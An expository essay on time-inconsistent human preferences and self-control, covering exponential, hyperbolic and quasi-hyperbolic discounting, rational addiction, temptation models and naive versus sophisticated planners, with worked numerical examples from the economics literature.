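# Time-inconsistent preferences, self-control and the divided self in human choice

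## Choosing between now and later: discounting and changes of mind

People often have to choose between something now and something better later. They spend or save, watch the match or finish the paper, have one more cigarette or stop today. Economists call these intertemporal choices, and psychologists study them as delay discounting. Sometimes a person decides well in advance and then reverses the decision when the day comes, despite having learned nothing new. Preferences that shift like this are time-inconsistent, and much of what people call self-control is the effort to stick to the earlier plan.

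In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) trace the study of choices between now and later to the Scottish economist John Rae, who asked in 1834 why some nations accumulate more wealth than others. Part of his answer was that a pleasure within reach excites the attention and is painful to put off. Theorists have since disagreed about how to describe a person who fails to follow their own plans. Some keep to a single agent with stable preferences. Others describe a series of selves at different dates, a planner trying to govern a doer, a bargain among successive motives, or a coalition of subagents, meaning parts of a mind with goals of their own.

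That mathematics needs two functions. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number, or the highest expected number when chance is involved. A discount function gives the weight the agent puts on a reward depending on how long it must wait. A future reward counts today for its utility multiplied by that weight. If dinner has a utility of 10 and the weight for a two-day wait is 0.8, dinner in two days counts for 8.

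A researcher watching people choose can easily confuse the discount function with the utility function. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. They may dislike waiting, or a second apple may add little to the first. A researcher who ignores the second possibility will overestimate the person's impatience. The worked examples below avoid this problem by stating rewards directly in units of utility.

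### Why a constant rate never changes the plan

The standard discount function, known as exponential discounting, comes from an article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. A person at the start of a stretch of time divides the utility of the period k steps away by (1+ρ)^k, where ρ is the discount rate, and adds up the results for all periods. If δ stands for 1/(1+ρ), a reward at delay D has weight δ^D, so each extra period of waiting removes the same proportion of the remaining value.

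*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility rather than explain patience. He planned to observe how someone spreads a sum of money over time and work back to the shape of their utility function, which he could do only if their discounting took some simple, known form. He picked a constant rate for simplicity. He noticed that, with a constant rate, a person who keeps re-planning, each time discounting from the present instant, will go on making the decisions they would have made at the outset. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of utility. Economists took up the model anyway, and Frederick and colleagues attributed its success to its simplicity and its likeness to the formula for compound interest.

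Samuelson did not address whether any other discount function would also keep a person to the plan. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who draws up the best plan for using up a fixed stock and may reconsider at any later date. Even if everything turns out as expected, the consumer will follow the plan only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate.

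Strotz used the calculus of variations, but his main argument needs only division. Let w(D) be the weight on a reward at delay D. Suppose a smaller reward A is D days away and a larger reward B comes g days after it. The person prefers to wait when B × w(D+g) exceeds A × w(D), or equivalently when w(D+g)/w(D) exceeds A/B. As the days pass, D shrinks while A, B and g stay the same. For the ranking of any two rewards to stay the same as time passes, the ratio w(D+g)/w(D) must therefore be the same for every D. Take g as one day. Then w(1)/w(0), w(2)/w(1), w(3)/w(2) and so on must all equal one number, δ, and with w(0) set at 1 the weight has to be δ^D. In Strotz's example, a constant rate makes the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 the same in 1956 as in 1957, so a person dividing their spending between those two years makes the same division whenever they are asked.

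Strotz's result assumes that a person's discount function depends on distance from today and stays the same over time, a condition people often omit. Strotz distinguished weights based on how far away a date is from weights based on the calendar. He might care about drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. In the second case the weight does not change as the day approaches, so he has no reason to change his mind. Frederick and colleagues add that someone may discount at one constant rate today and a different constant rate tomorrow. Such a person will abandon plans even though each day's discount function is exponential.

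Strotz saw no reason why people should naturally discount the future exponentially. He guessed that most people are born with a tendency to overweight the near future, and that parents and social pressure then train them to discount more steadily, though with lapses.

### Curves that cross

The best-known alternative came out of psychology laboratories. Around 1980 experimenters found that both pigeons and people would prefer the larger, later of two rewards when both were some way off, and the smaller, sooner one when it was close. George Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein showed this in pigeons in 1981, and Jay Solnick and colleagues had shown it in humans a year earlier. The pattern in people goes like this: someone prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, and also prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow. Ainslie had suggested in 1975 that value falls in inverse proportion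 to delay. Herrnstein, and later James Mazur, proposed the version that most psychologists now use, in which a reward A at delay D has the value

A/(1+kD).

In hyperbolic discounting, the constant k sets how steeply a reward's value falls with delay, and the reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k. With k = 1 per day, it loses half its value over the first day of waiting. Over the eighth day, it falls from 1/8 to 1/9 of its immediate value, a loss of only 11 per cent. Under exponential discounting, it would lose the same percentage on both days.

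A person with k = 1 per day is choosing between 5 units on a certain day and 12 units two days later. A week before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 5/8, or 0.63, and the larger one is worth 12/10, or 1.20, so the person prefers to wait. On the day itself, the 5 units are worth 5 and the 12 units, still two days away, are worth 12/3, or 4, so the person prefers the smaller reward. If D is the number of days until the smaller reward, the two values are equal when 5/(1+D) = 12/(3+D), which gives D = 3/7. The preference reverses about 10 hours before the smaller reward is due, even though the person has learned nothing new.

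Only some pairs of rewards produce a flip. With a two-day gap and k = 1, the sooner reward's weight is three times the later one's when the sooner reward is available immediately, and the ratio falls towards 1 as both rewards move further into the future. A later reward more than three times the size of the sooner one is therefore preferred at every distance. A later reward between one and three times the size, as with 12 against 5, is preferred from far enough away but not up close.

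Economists mostly prefer a different formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson took up in 1997. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, write it as today's utility plus β times the exponentially discounted sum of all later utilities. A reward available now counts in full, and a reward at any delay D above zero has the weight βδ^D. This is quasi-hyperbolic, or β–δ, discounting. With β equal to 1 it is Samuelson's model again. With β below 1 everything that isn't immediate takes one extra cut of the same size, however near or far it is. (The 220 estimates that Imai and colleagues collected put β below 1 on average, with a great deal of variation between studies.)

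The table below shows the three functions applied to the same pair of rewards. Each cell gives the value of the 5 units, followed by the value of the 12 units.

| Time until the 5 units | Exponential, δ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | β–δ, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.05 and 1.61 | 0.63 and 1.20 | 1.20 and 2.32 |
| 1 day | 4.00 and 6.14 | 2.50 and 3.00 | 2.25 and 4.37 |
| 3/7 of a day | 4.54 and 6.98 | 3.50 and 3.50 | 2.39 and 4.65 |
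| None | 5.00 and 7.68 | 5.00 and 4.00 | 5.00 and 4.86 |

In the exponential column, the ratio between the two values is the same in every row. In the hyperbolic column, the gap closes gradually, and the chooser switches to the smaller reward while it is still hours away. The β–δ chooser switches only in the last row, because until then both rewards lie in the future and β reduces them equally. Temptation therefore builds for the hyperbolic chooser as the reward gets nearer, but affects the β–δ chooser only once the reward is available. This makes the definition of "now" important in the β–δ model, where the economist has to decide whether a period is a day or a month.

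If β is only a little below 1, a preference reverses only when the two rewards are close in value. With β = 0.9, a person switches to the smaller, immediate reward only if the larger, later one is worth less than about 11 per cent more after ordinary exponential discounting.

Some of the evidence for a curve of this general shape may have another explanation. In a 1981 study that Frederick and colleagues cite, Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need in a month, a year or ten years to make up for not getting 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20, 50 and 100 dollars, which work out at annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Impatience seems to fall steeply with delay here, but Daniel Read pointed out in 2001 that the longer delays are also longer intervals, and that people may discount more per month when the time is divided into smaller pieces. He asked about a two-year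 interval and about the three eight-month intervals within it. The three short intervals gave roughly equal rates, with no decline, and when compounded they came to more discounting than the two years taken whole.

Read's result is a problem for evidence like Thaler's, but much less so for the reversals, where the gap is one day in both questions and only its distance from the present differs. Frederick and colleagues also found that the discount rate stopped falling across studies with horizons longer than a year. That fits the β–δ formula better than a pure hyperbola, whose rate should keep falling.

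### Impatience, present bias and inconsistency

Ordinary talk about short-sightedness mixes up impatience, present bias and time inconsistency. Impatience is a preference for getting things sooner. An exponential chooser with δ = 0.6 is very impatient. When the 5 units are available, they value the 12 units at 4.32 and take the 5. But they would have made the same choice a week earlier, so they have no broken resolution to regret. Present bias is the extra weight, beyond impatience, that someone puts on whatever happens *now*, and β measures it. Time inconsistency is preferring one of two dated rewards at one time and the other later. Cheung points out that a measure of general patience predicts how near-sighted someone's choices are but does not specifically predict whether they give in to temptation. A survey that reports only that a group has a high discount rate therefore gives little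 information about self-control.

Present bias normally leads to inconsistency, but the reversal experiments do not show this directly, because subjects answered both questions in the same session. Someone who today prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, and also prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, has not contradicted themselves, because these are two different choices. To conclude that they will take the 100 dollars when the 30 days are up, we have to assume that they will then feel about "now" and "tomorrow" as they do today.

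Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated and tested three assumptions. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, a person's ranking of two dated payments depends on the amounts and the gap between the dates, but not on how far off the pair is. They are time-invariant if the person judges payments by their distance from the day of choosing, whatever the date (Halevy compares this to reading a stopwatch rather than a calendar). They are time-consistent if the person ranks two particular dated payments the same way whenever they are asked.

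Suppose we want to know how much extra someone needs to wait one week for 100 dollars. We can ask today about this week and next week. We can also ask today about weeks 4 and 5. Finally, we can come back in week 4 and ask about weeks 4 and 5 again. Stationarity makes the first and second answers equal, time invariance makes the first and third equal, and time consistency makes the second and third equal. Any two of these equalities imply the other. A single session supplies only the first two answers, so it can test only stationarity, and any conclusion about time invariance or time consistency rests on assumption.

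The assumption can fail in either direction. A student who doesn't quite trust the experimenter may prefer 100 dollars now to 105 next week, yet prefer 105 dollars in week 5 to 100 in week 4, because money that is still there after four weeks will probably be there after five. If they still choose to wait when week 4 comes, they have not changed their mind, even though their preferences are not stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with an example in which a person's preferences about wine violate stationarity, but the person never disagrees with their later self about whether to have wine on day 10. In the other direction, a student may choose to wait in both of today's questions, then find themselves short of cash in week 4 and take the 100 dollars.

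Halevy ran the three-question test on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between 100 dollars and a sum one week later that ranged from 99 to 110 dollars, and after four weeks they chose again without seeing their earlier answers. Random draws decided which students received the 100-dollar stakes and which of their choices counted. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 gave exactly the same answer about weeks 4 and 5 both times, or 70 ignoring differences of a single dollar. Of the 66 students who were stationary on the first day, 25 later changed their answer, while 15 of the 51 who were not stationary stuck to their plan. Relying on the first session alone would therefore have misjudged 40 of the 117 students, about a third. In a second version with 59 students, where only the later choices counted for payment, it would have misjudged 15,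 about a quarter.

Some of this must be noise, since the strict count treats a one-dollar difference as a change of mind. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient when the sooner payment was immediate and 24 became less so. Halevy could not statistically distinguish this split from chance. Roughly half of the 37 had taken every immediate payment in one of the lists, which he interprets as a sign that they were short of cash. The experiment covers small sums and a one-week delay, and it doesn't refute present bias, but it does show that a preference reversal within one session is weak evidence about what the same person will do later. Cheung considers asking the same people again later the more direct test, but most studies don't do this because it costs more and some participants drop out.

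### Seeing it coming

What people with inconsistent preferences do depends heavily on whether they expect to change their minds. Economists call people naive if they do not foresee that they will be present-biased in the future, and sophisticated if they do. In the β–δ model, a naive person has a β below 1 today but believes it will be 1 from tomorrow on.

Strotz described both people who recognise that their later preferences will conflict with their present plans and people who don't. He called someone who doesn't a "spendthrift". Spendthrifts make a sensible plan for the years ahead, start it by indulging a little, make a new plan the next month, and never reach the austere part. Strotz gives the example of the smoker who will stop after the weekend. People who recognise the conflict can precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz did this himself by having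 his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, at the cost of some interest. Or they can plan consistently, rejecting every plan they know they would not carry through and choosing the best of the rest. He considered none of this irrational, since today's person has a different discount function from yesterday's. He even called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals", an idea that later economists turned into games between a person's selves at different dates.

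In the running example, a naive hyperbolic chooser expects a week ahead to get the 12 units, does nothing to protect them, and ends up with 5. A sophisticated chooser knows that, left alone, they will take the 5 units, which are worth 0.63 from a week away. They should therefore accept an offer to lock the smaller reward away, even if it uses up close to half of the 12 units. The limit is 6.25 remaining units, because 6.25 units nine days away are also worth 0.63. But they have to accept the lock early. Six hours before the smaller reward is due, the 5 units are worth 4.00 and the 12 units 3.69, so the same person would refuse the lock even if it were free.

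## The case for one agent with one set of preferences

Several economists argue that a person has a single, stable set of preferences. They attribute apparent inner conflict to prices and constraints, the after-effects of earlier choices, the strain of resisting temptation, or error. Some measured impatience may only mean that people find the questions hard, or that they reasonably doubt a delayed reward will arrive. These economists have to show that one set of preferences can produce the behaviour that others take as evidence of a divided self, including addiction and a willingness to pay for fewer options, such as by locking a reward away.

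### Stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave the view its most ambitious form. Arguing over tastes, they wrote, is as pointless as arguing over the Rocky Mountains, since both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They admitted that nobody could prove directly that tastes are stable and shared, and defended the assumption as a method. Because a change in taste can account for any change in behaviour, citing one ends the search for an explanation, while holding tastes fixed makes economists keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

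To make this work, Stigler and Becker counted costs beyond market prices, such as time. In their main example, people use time and skill to produce music appreciation. Listening builds the skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation later on. People therefore produce more of it as they gain exposure, though their tastes stay the same. Heroin works in reverse, because each dose means that later euphoria takes more heroin to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly drops as a result, they will buy more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

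Stigler and Becker explained habit in a similar way. Comparing sellers takes effort, so a shopper who returns to the same one without checking prices each time may do better overall than one who compares them every time. Old people may change their habits less than young people because they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills.

Stigler and Becker also doubted that people discount the future at all. If someone's taste for consumption in 1984 grows as 1984 approaches, their tastes are not stable, and Stigler and Becker knew of no significant behaviour that the assumption of discounting had helped to explain. The unitary view doesn't require people not to discount, because, as Strotz showed, a person who discounts at a constant rate sticks to their plan. Becker assumed a constant discount rate when he returned to addiction a decade later.

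### The addict who sees it coming

In Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), a person's utility at any moment depends on how much of the addictive good they consume now, on everything else they consume, and on a stock built up by past use. The stock grows with each use and decays over time. If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes the person worse off but increases the utility they get from one more unit. The person knows all this and chooses the plan that maximizes their lifetime utility.

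Consider an example with invented numbers, in which someone is planning for two years and does not discount the future. If they didn't smoke the year before, a year is worth 10 units without cigarettes and 13 with them. If they did smoke the year before, it is worth 7 without and 12 with. Past smoking makes them worse off whether or not they smoke now, but it raises the gain from smoking from 3 units to 5. The table gives the total value of each plan after subtracting the cost of the cigarettes.

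| Plan | Smoking costs 1 in both years | Smoking costs 1 this year and 4.5 next year |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoke | 20 | 20 |
| Smoke this year only | 19 | 19 |
| Smoke next year only | 22 | 18.5 |
| Smoke in both years | 23 | 19.5 |

At the low price the person smokes in both years. If they learn today that the price will go up next year, they never start, even though this year's price hasn't changed. A myopic person, who ignores next year, smokes now because 3 units of benefit cost only 1. When the price goes up they keep smoking, since it then adds 5 units and costs 4.5, and they end up with 19.5 units instead of 20.

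Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. Past use makes another unit more attractive, but it can also make the future harm from another unit greater. For the simple (quadratic) utility functions they analyse, the attraction wins when

(ρ + 2d) × a > b.

Here ρ is the discount rate, d is the rate at which the stock decays, a measures how much past use raises the benefit of another unit, and b measures how quickly the harm from a larger stock increases. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, though even a perfectly patient person can become addicted.

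When the attraction is strong enough, the model has a threshold. Consumption rises if the stock is above it and falls towards zero if the stock is below it, which Becker and Murphy think is why few people smoke just a little. A temporary shock, such as peer pressure in adolescence or a tour of duty in Vietnam, can push someone over the threshold and leave them addicted after it ends. The strongest addictions end only "cold turkey". Once a person expects to consume little in future, they have little reason to consume a lot today, so they stop at once and accept a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain.

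Becker and Murphy treat present and future use of an addictive good as parts of one consistent plan, unlike theories in which an addictive and a non-addictive personality fight for control. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term costs. The theory doesn't require addicts to be happy. A divorce or a death may have driven them to the drug, and Becker and Murphy argue that they would be even unhappier without it.

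### Do future prices change smoking today?

Becker and Murphy regard the response to anticipated price rises as a major way to tell a rational addict from a myopic one. Early tests on cigarettes seemed to support their theory of rational addiction, though not for everyone. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka 1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and more educated ones.

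The usual test of rational addiction is whether consumption in one period depends on consumption in the next period as well as the previous one. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to aggregate sales of milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared rationally addictive. In their simulations, the test was likely to give false positives when sales were strongly correlated from one period to the next, or when even a little of the variation in prices was a response to demand. A later version of the test finds forward-looking addiction in cigarettes but not in milk. The problem may therefore be the statistics rather than the theory, though the early results are still weak support for it.

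Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, used a more direct test. American states often pass a cigarette tax rise some time before it takes effect, so smokers can know about the higher price before they have to pay it. Using monthly data, they found that consumption dropped when a state had announced a rise. The working-paper version also reports that the earlier evidence for a response to future prices was very fragile.

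The drop may have another cause. *Price Isn't Everything*, a study of smoking among pregnant women around changes in state cigarette taxes, points out that influences other than price can shift over the same months. If opinion is turning against smoking while a legislature debates a tax, for instance, people may smoke less before the tax takes effect without considering next year's price.

Even if smokers do respond to future prices, that would show only that they look ahead, since a present-biased smoker who expects to be smoking next year also has reason to care what cigarettes will cost then. Gruber and Kőszegi kept the addictive stock from Becker and Murphy's model but replaced its constant discounting with time-inconsistent preferences. They cited strong evidence that smokers underestimate how hard it is to quit and look for devices to help them. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*,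 Gruber and Mullainathan judged that the existing evidence on smoking was equally consistent with both models.

The choice between the models matters for policy. A tax makes a time-consistent smoker worse off, so under rational addiction the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to others. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, a later paper on cigarette taxes, reaches very different advice using the time-inconsistent model.

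Becker and Murphy's model does not easily explain demand for quitting devices. Their addict may pay for something that makes stopping less painful, but has no reason to pay just to make cigarettes unavailable. A defender of the single agent therefore needs a different explanation of why anyone would want fewer options.

### Wanting a shorter menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, supply one. Their person chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from that menu at lunchtime. In the morning they would rather have a healthy lunch, but they know that a burger will tempt them if it is available. Two functions describe each meal x. The first, u(x), is how good the meal is when there is nothing else on the menu, and the second, v(x), is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

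U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

At lunch the person eats whatever has the highest u + v. The value of the menu is the u of that meal, minus the gap in v between the most tempting item and the one they eat. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret that gap as the cost of self-control. The cost is zero for someone who eats the most tempting item.

Let a salad have u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5, and a menu with only the burger is worth 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If both are available, u + v is 5 for the salad and 4 for the burger, so the person eats the salad. But the burger's temptation of 2 is still subtracted, so the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The person would give up as much as 2 units to have the burger taken off the menu, even though they know they wouldn't eat it.

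If the burger's temptation rises from 2 to 4, it scores 6 against the salad's 5 and the person gives in. The two-item menu is then worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the burger alone. Committing to the salad is now worth 3 units, and making the burger more tempting would not raise that value, because the person has already stopped resisting.

These preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer extend the ranking of menus to pairs of a menu and the meal eaten from it. In the first example, salad from the salad-only menu is worth 5, salad from the menu that also offers a burger is worth 3, and a burger is worth 2 with or without salad on the menu. Using this one ranking, the person prefers the salad-only menu in the morning because salad without temptation ranks higher than salad with it, and at lunch they choose the best pair still available.

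An ordinary chooser judges a menu by its best item, so extra options never do any harm. But a person can want an option removed without fearing that a later self will take it. The salad eater has no such fear and will still pay for a shorter menu. Preferring a shorter menu therefore does not prove that a person consists of several selves.

It also gives an observable difference from Strotz's account. A consistent planner of Strotz's kind, who foresees that they will eat the salad, gains nothing from removing the burger. The two accounts agree about behaviour only in the limiting case where temptation always wins. (Whether people in daily life actually pay for restrictions is a separate matter.)

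Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) later applied the idea to dated rewards in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, which offers a time-consistent model of the preference reversals that had motivated the theories of changing preferences. They state that, in finite-horizon settings, the model covers all the behaviour that the time-inconsistent approach can generate and also allows for self-control.

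### Whether temptation is a second self

Critics can reply that v is still a second self, since it ranks the meals differently from u and determines the choice when it is strong enough. Bénabou and Pycia gave this objection a formal basis in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*. They showed that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can be rewritten as a conflict between a planner and a doer inside one person, and that this conflict uses up utility. On that reading, the 2 units lost when the burger is on the menu are the utility used up in the conflict.

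One reply is that a formula with two terms does not imply two agents, since one person can weigh price against sunlight when buying a house. Gul and Pesendorfer recover both functions from one person's ranking of menus: u is the value of each single-item menu, and v comes from how the value of a larger menu changes as its tempting item varies. But the planner-and-doer version rewrites the same formula, so choices between menus can't show whether there is one agent or two.

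A more serious worry is that a theorist may be able to make any behaviour fit a single ranking by describing the outcomes finely enough, for example by treating "salad" and "salad next to a burger" as different outcomes. Gul and Pesendorfer answer this with axioms that rule some behaviour out. Besides the standard requirements of expected utility theory, they assume Set Betweenness: if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu must rank no higher than A and no lower than B. This implies that only the most tempting item on a menu can do harm. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that the axiom would be violated if temptations added up, so that a menu of salad, burger and cake was worse than both salad with burger and salad with cake. Observing such a ranking would therefore be evidence against the theory.

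Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, objects on different grounds. He grants that a single utility function suits problems with one clear objective, such as maximising profit, and that it can predict some choices remarkably well. But he argues that it leaves out how people decide. A single-utility model can attribute a self-defeating choice to underestimating the likelihood or size of the consequences, or to discounting them too heavily. Embrey's framework adds the possibility that the person acted without considering the consequences at all. He thinks this matters in practice, because the single-utility account implies that people deliberately choose their poor outcomes, except those caused by bad luck.

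The two readings also differ over who gains when the burger is taken off the menu. In Strotz's framework, removing it is a clear improvement only if every self is better off, and the lunchtime self who wanted the burger is not. Gul and Pesendorfer can say that the person is better off, because in their formula an unchosen temptation only lowers the person's utility. Anyone who takes v to be a doer with interests of its own would have to count what the doer loses.

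## The person as a series of selves at different dates

Behavioural economists usually model the choices of a person with inconsistent preferences as a game with one player, called a self, for each date. Each self decides what the person does on its own date and has no direct control over what the other selves do. It cares about the later selves but gives extra weight to its own date.

The mathematics used to model a person as a series of selves was first developed to model generations. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied how much a society saves when each generation makes its own decision. In their setting, the bias towards the present comes from parents' imperfect altruism towards their children (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2015). Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrowed their β–δ formula and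 replaced the generations with one person's successive selves. In his model, a woman of 40 treats herself at 41 roughly as a loving but slightly selfish parent treats a child.

### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) uses a simple case in which a person must do something exactly once by a deadline. At each date the person either does it or waits, and cannot commit in advance to a later date. A person who has not done it before the last date must do it then.

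"Doing It Now or Later" gives the example of someone who has four weeks to write a report and can only write it on a Saturday, which means missing that week's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and then 13 to the person. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, missing today's film counts at its full value, and missing any later film counts at half.

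A time-consistent person, whose β is 1, writes the report on the first Saturday and loses 3. On that Saturday, the naive person values the loss from missing the second film at only 2.5, so they go to the cinema and plan to write the report the following week. A week later they make the same calculation about the third film.

The sophisticated person knows that a plan for next week is only a forecast, and makes that forecast by working backwards from the last Saturday. On the fourth Saturday they would have to write. On the third they would wait, because half of 13 is 6.5, which is less than 8. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean missing the fourth film, which counts as 6.5, so they would write then and lose only 5. On the first Saturday they can wait, because they expect to write on the second, and half of 5 is less than 3.

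| Saturday | Cost of writing now | What the naive person expects waiting to cost | What the sophisticated person expects waiting to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | 13 | No choice | No choice |

Each person writes on the first Saturday when they expect waiting to be no better. The sophisticated person writes on the second Saturday, while the naive person waits until the fourth and misses the best film of the month.

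Being partly aware of the problem may not help. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention people who know they will be present-biased but underestimate by how much. Suppose someone's β is 0.5 but they expect it to be 0.7 from next week. On the second Saturday they predict that they will write on the third, since 8 is less than 0.7 × 13, so they wait. On the third Saturday their β is still 0.5, and they put off writing until the fourth, as the naive person does.

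### When foresight makes things worse

If the person has a coupon for one film instead of a report to write, the same numbers become rewards. The time-consistent person waits for the fourth film and gets 13. The naive person passes up the first two films because half of 13, or 6.5, is more than 3 or 5, but uses the coupon on the third Saturday because 8 is more than 6.5.

| Saturday | Value of going now | What the naive person expects waiting to be worth | What the sophisticated person expects waiting to be worth |
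|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | 13 | No choice | No choice |

The sophisticated person knows they would use the coupon on the third Saturday rather than wait for the fourth film. On the second Saturday, then, waiting would get them only the third film, which is worth 4 to them that day, so they would see the second film. On the first Saturday, waiting would get them only the second film, worth 2.5 to them that day, so they use the coupon immediately on the worst film. They have the same preferences as the naive person and predict their own behavior more accurately, but they get a film worth 3 while the naive person gets one worth 8.

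In both examples, the sophisticated person finds waiting less attractive than the naive person does, because they don't trust their later selves to choose sensibly. This helps when they are tempted to put something off but hurts when they are tempted to take something too early. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for a task done once, the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one.

Sophisticated people may even act sooner than someone with no self-control problem. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person has to write a paper over a weekend full of televised sport. Saturday is the best time to write it, but the sophisticated person foresees that Saturday's self would leave it until Sunday, and so writes a worse paper on Friday night.

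A small bias can do a lot of harm. Suppose a chore takes 1 unit of effort this week and 10 per cent more each week for 25 weeks. A person with β = 0.9 weighs next week's effort at 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99, of this week's. The naive person therefore puts the chore off until the last week, when it takes about 9.8 units, while the sophisticated person does it in the first week. If the growing amount is a reward instead, the naive person waits until the 24th week and collects about 9, while the sophisticated person takes 1 in the first week. O'Donoghue and Rabin show more generally that a slight bias can badly hurt only naive people when the burden is immediate, and only sophisticated people when the reward is immediate.

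O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the second case to a prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times. Each player expects betrayal in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the two-player game, a little uncertainty about the other player can restore cooperation for most of the rounds. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that something similar may protect sophisticated people, but it would require a self to be unsure of its own β and to learn about it from what earlier selves did.

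The result also depends on the person being able to see only one film. Suppose the films on three dates are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one coupon, the sophisticated person uses it on the first date. With two, they skip the first film and see the other two, because if they used a coupon on the first date, they would use the other on the second and miss the third film. O'Donoghue and Rabin think foresight probably helps more often than it hurts, including with addiction, but they found no principle that guarantees it.

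Researchers who look for inconsistent preferences only among people who pay to restrict their own choices will miss naive people, who see no need for restrictions. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a task that can be done for a reward of 1 at no cost on the first date, a reward of 8 at an immediate cost of 5 on the second, or no reward at a cost of 1 on the third. The naive person passes up the first date because they expect to do the task on the second, but then puts it off because of the immediate cost and does it on the third for no reward. Nobody with consistent preferences over these payoffs would do that. The behavior also differs from that of Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, who correctly predicts what they will choose at lunch.

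### Savings that later selves can't reach

On the first Saturday, the sophisticated coupon-holder would buy a non-refundable ticket for the fourth film, which is worth 6.5 to them against 3 for the film showing now. Collins, in *Commitment*, a chapter of teaching notes, applies the same reasoning to saving up for a jacket. Someone with β = 1/2 can spend 10 units in each of three months, or save everything and have a jacket worth 45 in the third. At the start, saving is worth 22.5 and spending 20. A month later the person has 20 units in hand, and spending rather than saving is now worth 25, against 22.5 for the jacket. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts saving. If a shop will hold the jacket in return for a deposit and a fee worth 1 unit, they accept, even though they would not need to pay the fee if they trusted themselves to save, because the arrangement is worth 21.5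 to them against 20 for spending.

Laibson argued that ordinary assets serve the same purpose on a much larger scale. In his model, a consumer has a cash account and an illiquid asset, and the money from selling the asset arrives one period after the decision to sell. This year's self can therefore spend only this year's pay and whatever cash last year's self left available. Like the goose that laid the golden eggs, the asset gives large benefits over time but a heavy loss to anyone who tries to get them all at once. Laibson counted pensions, houses and durable goods among such assets, and estimated that they made up over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion that American households held at the end of 1994.

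The delay makes the person behave patiently. When this year's self decides how much cash to leave for next year, it compares next year with the years after. All of those years are in the future, so β reduces their value equally and doesn't affect the choice. But this year's self can't stop next year's self from spending that year's pay. In Laibson's main example, pay alternates predictably between high and low years, and the person owns assets worth about three years' income. Their spending still changes by about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent change in pay. An exponential discounter free to draw on those savings would smooth spending across the high and low years. Laibson offered this mechanism as an explanation for the finding that household spending follows even predictable changes in income.

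His model also implies that easier credit can do harm. If people can borrow instantly against the illiquid asset, it no longer restrains their spending. Laibson calculated that, with β = 0.6, the economy's stock of capital would eventually fall from 3 years' output to 2.7, and people would need a one-off payment of 9 per cent of a year's output to accept the change. With β = 0.8 the payment would be only 1.6 per cent. He left out the value of borrowing in an unforeseen emergency, which might outweigh these losses.

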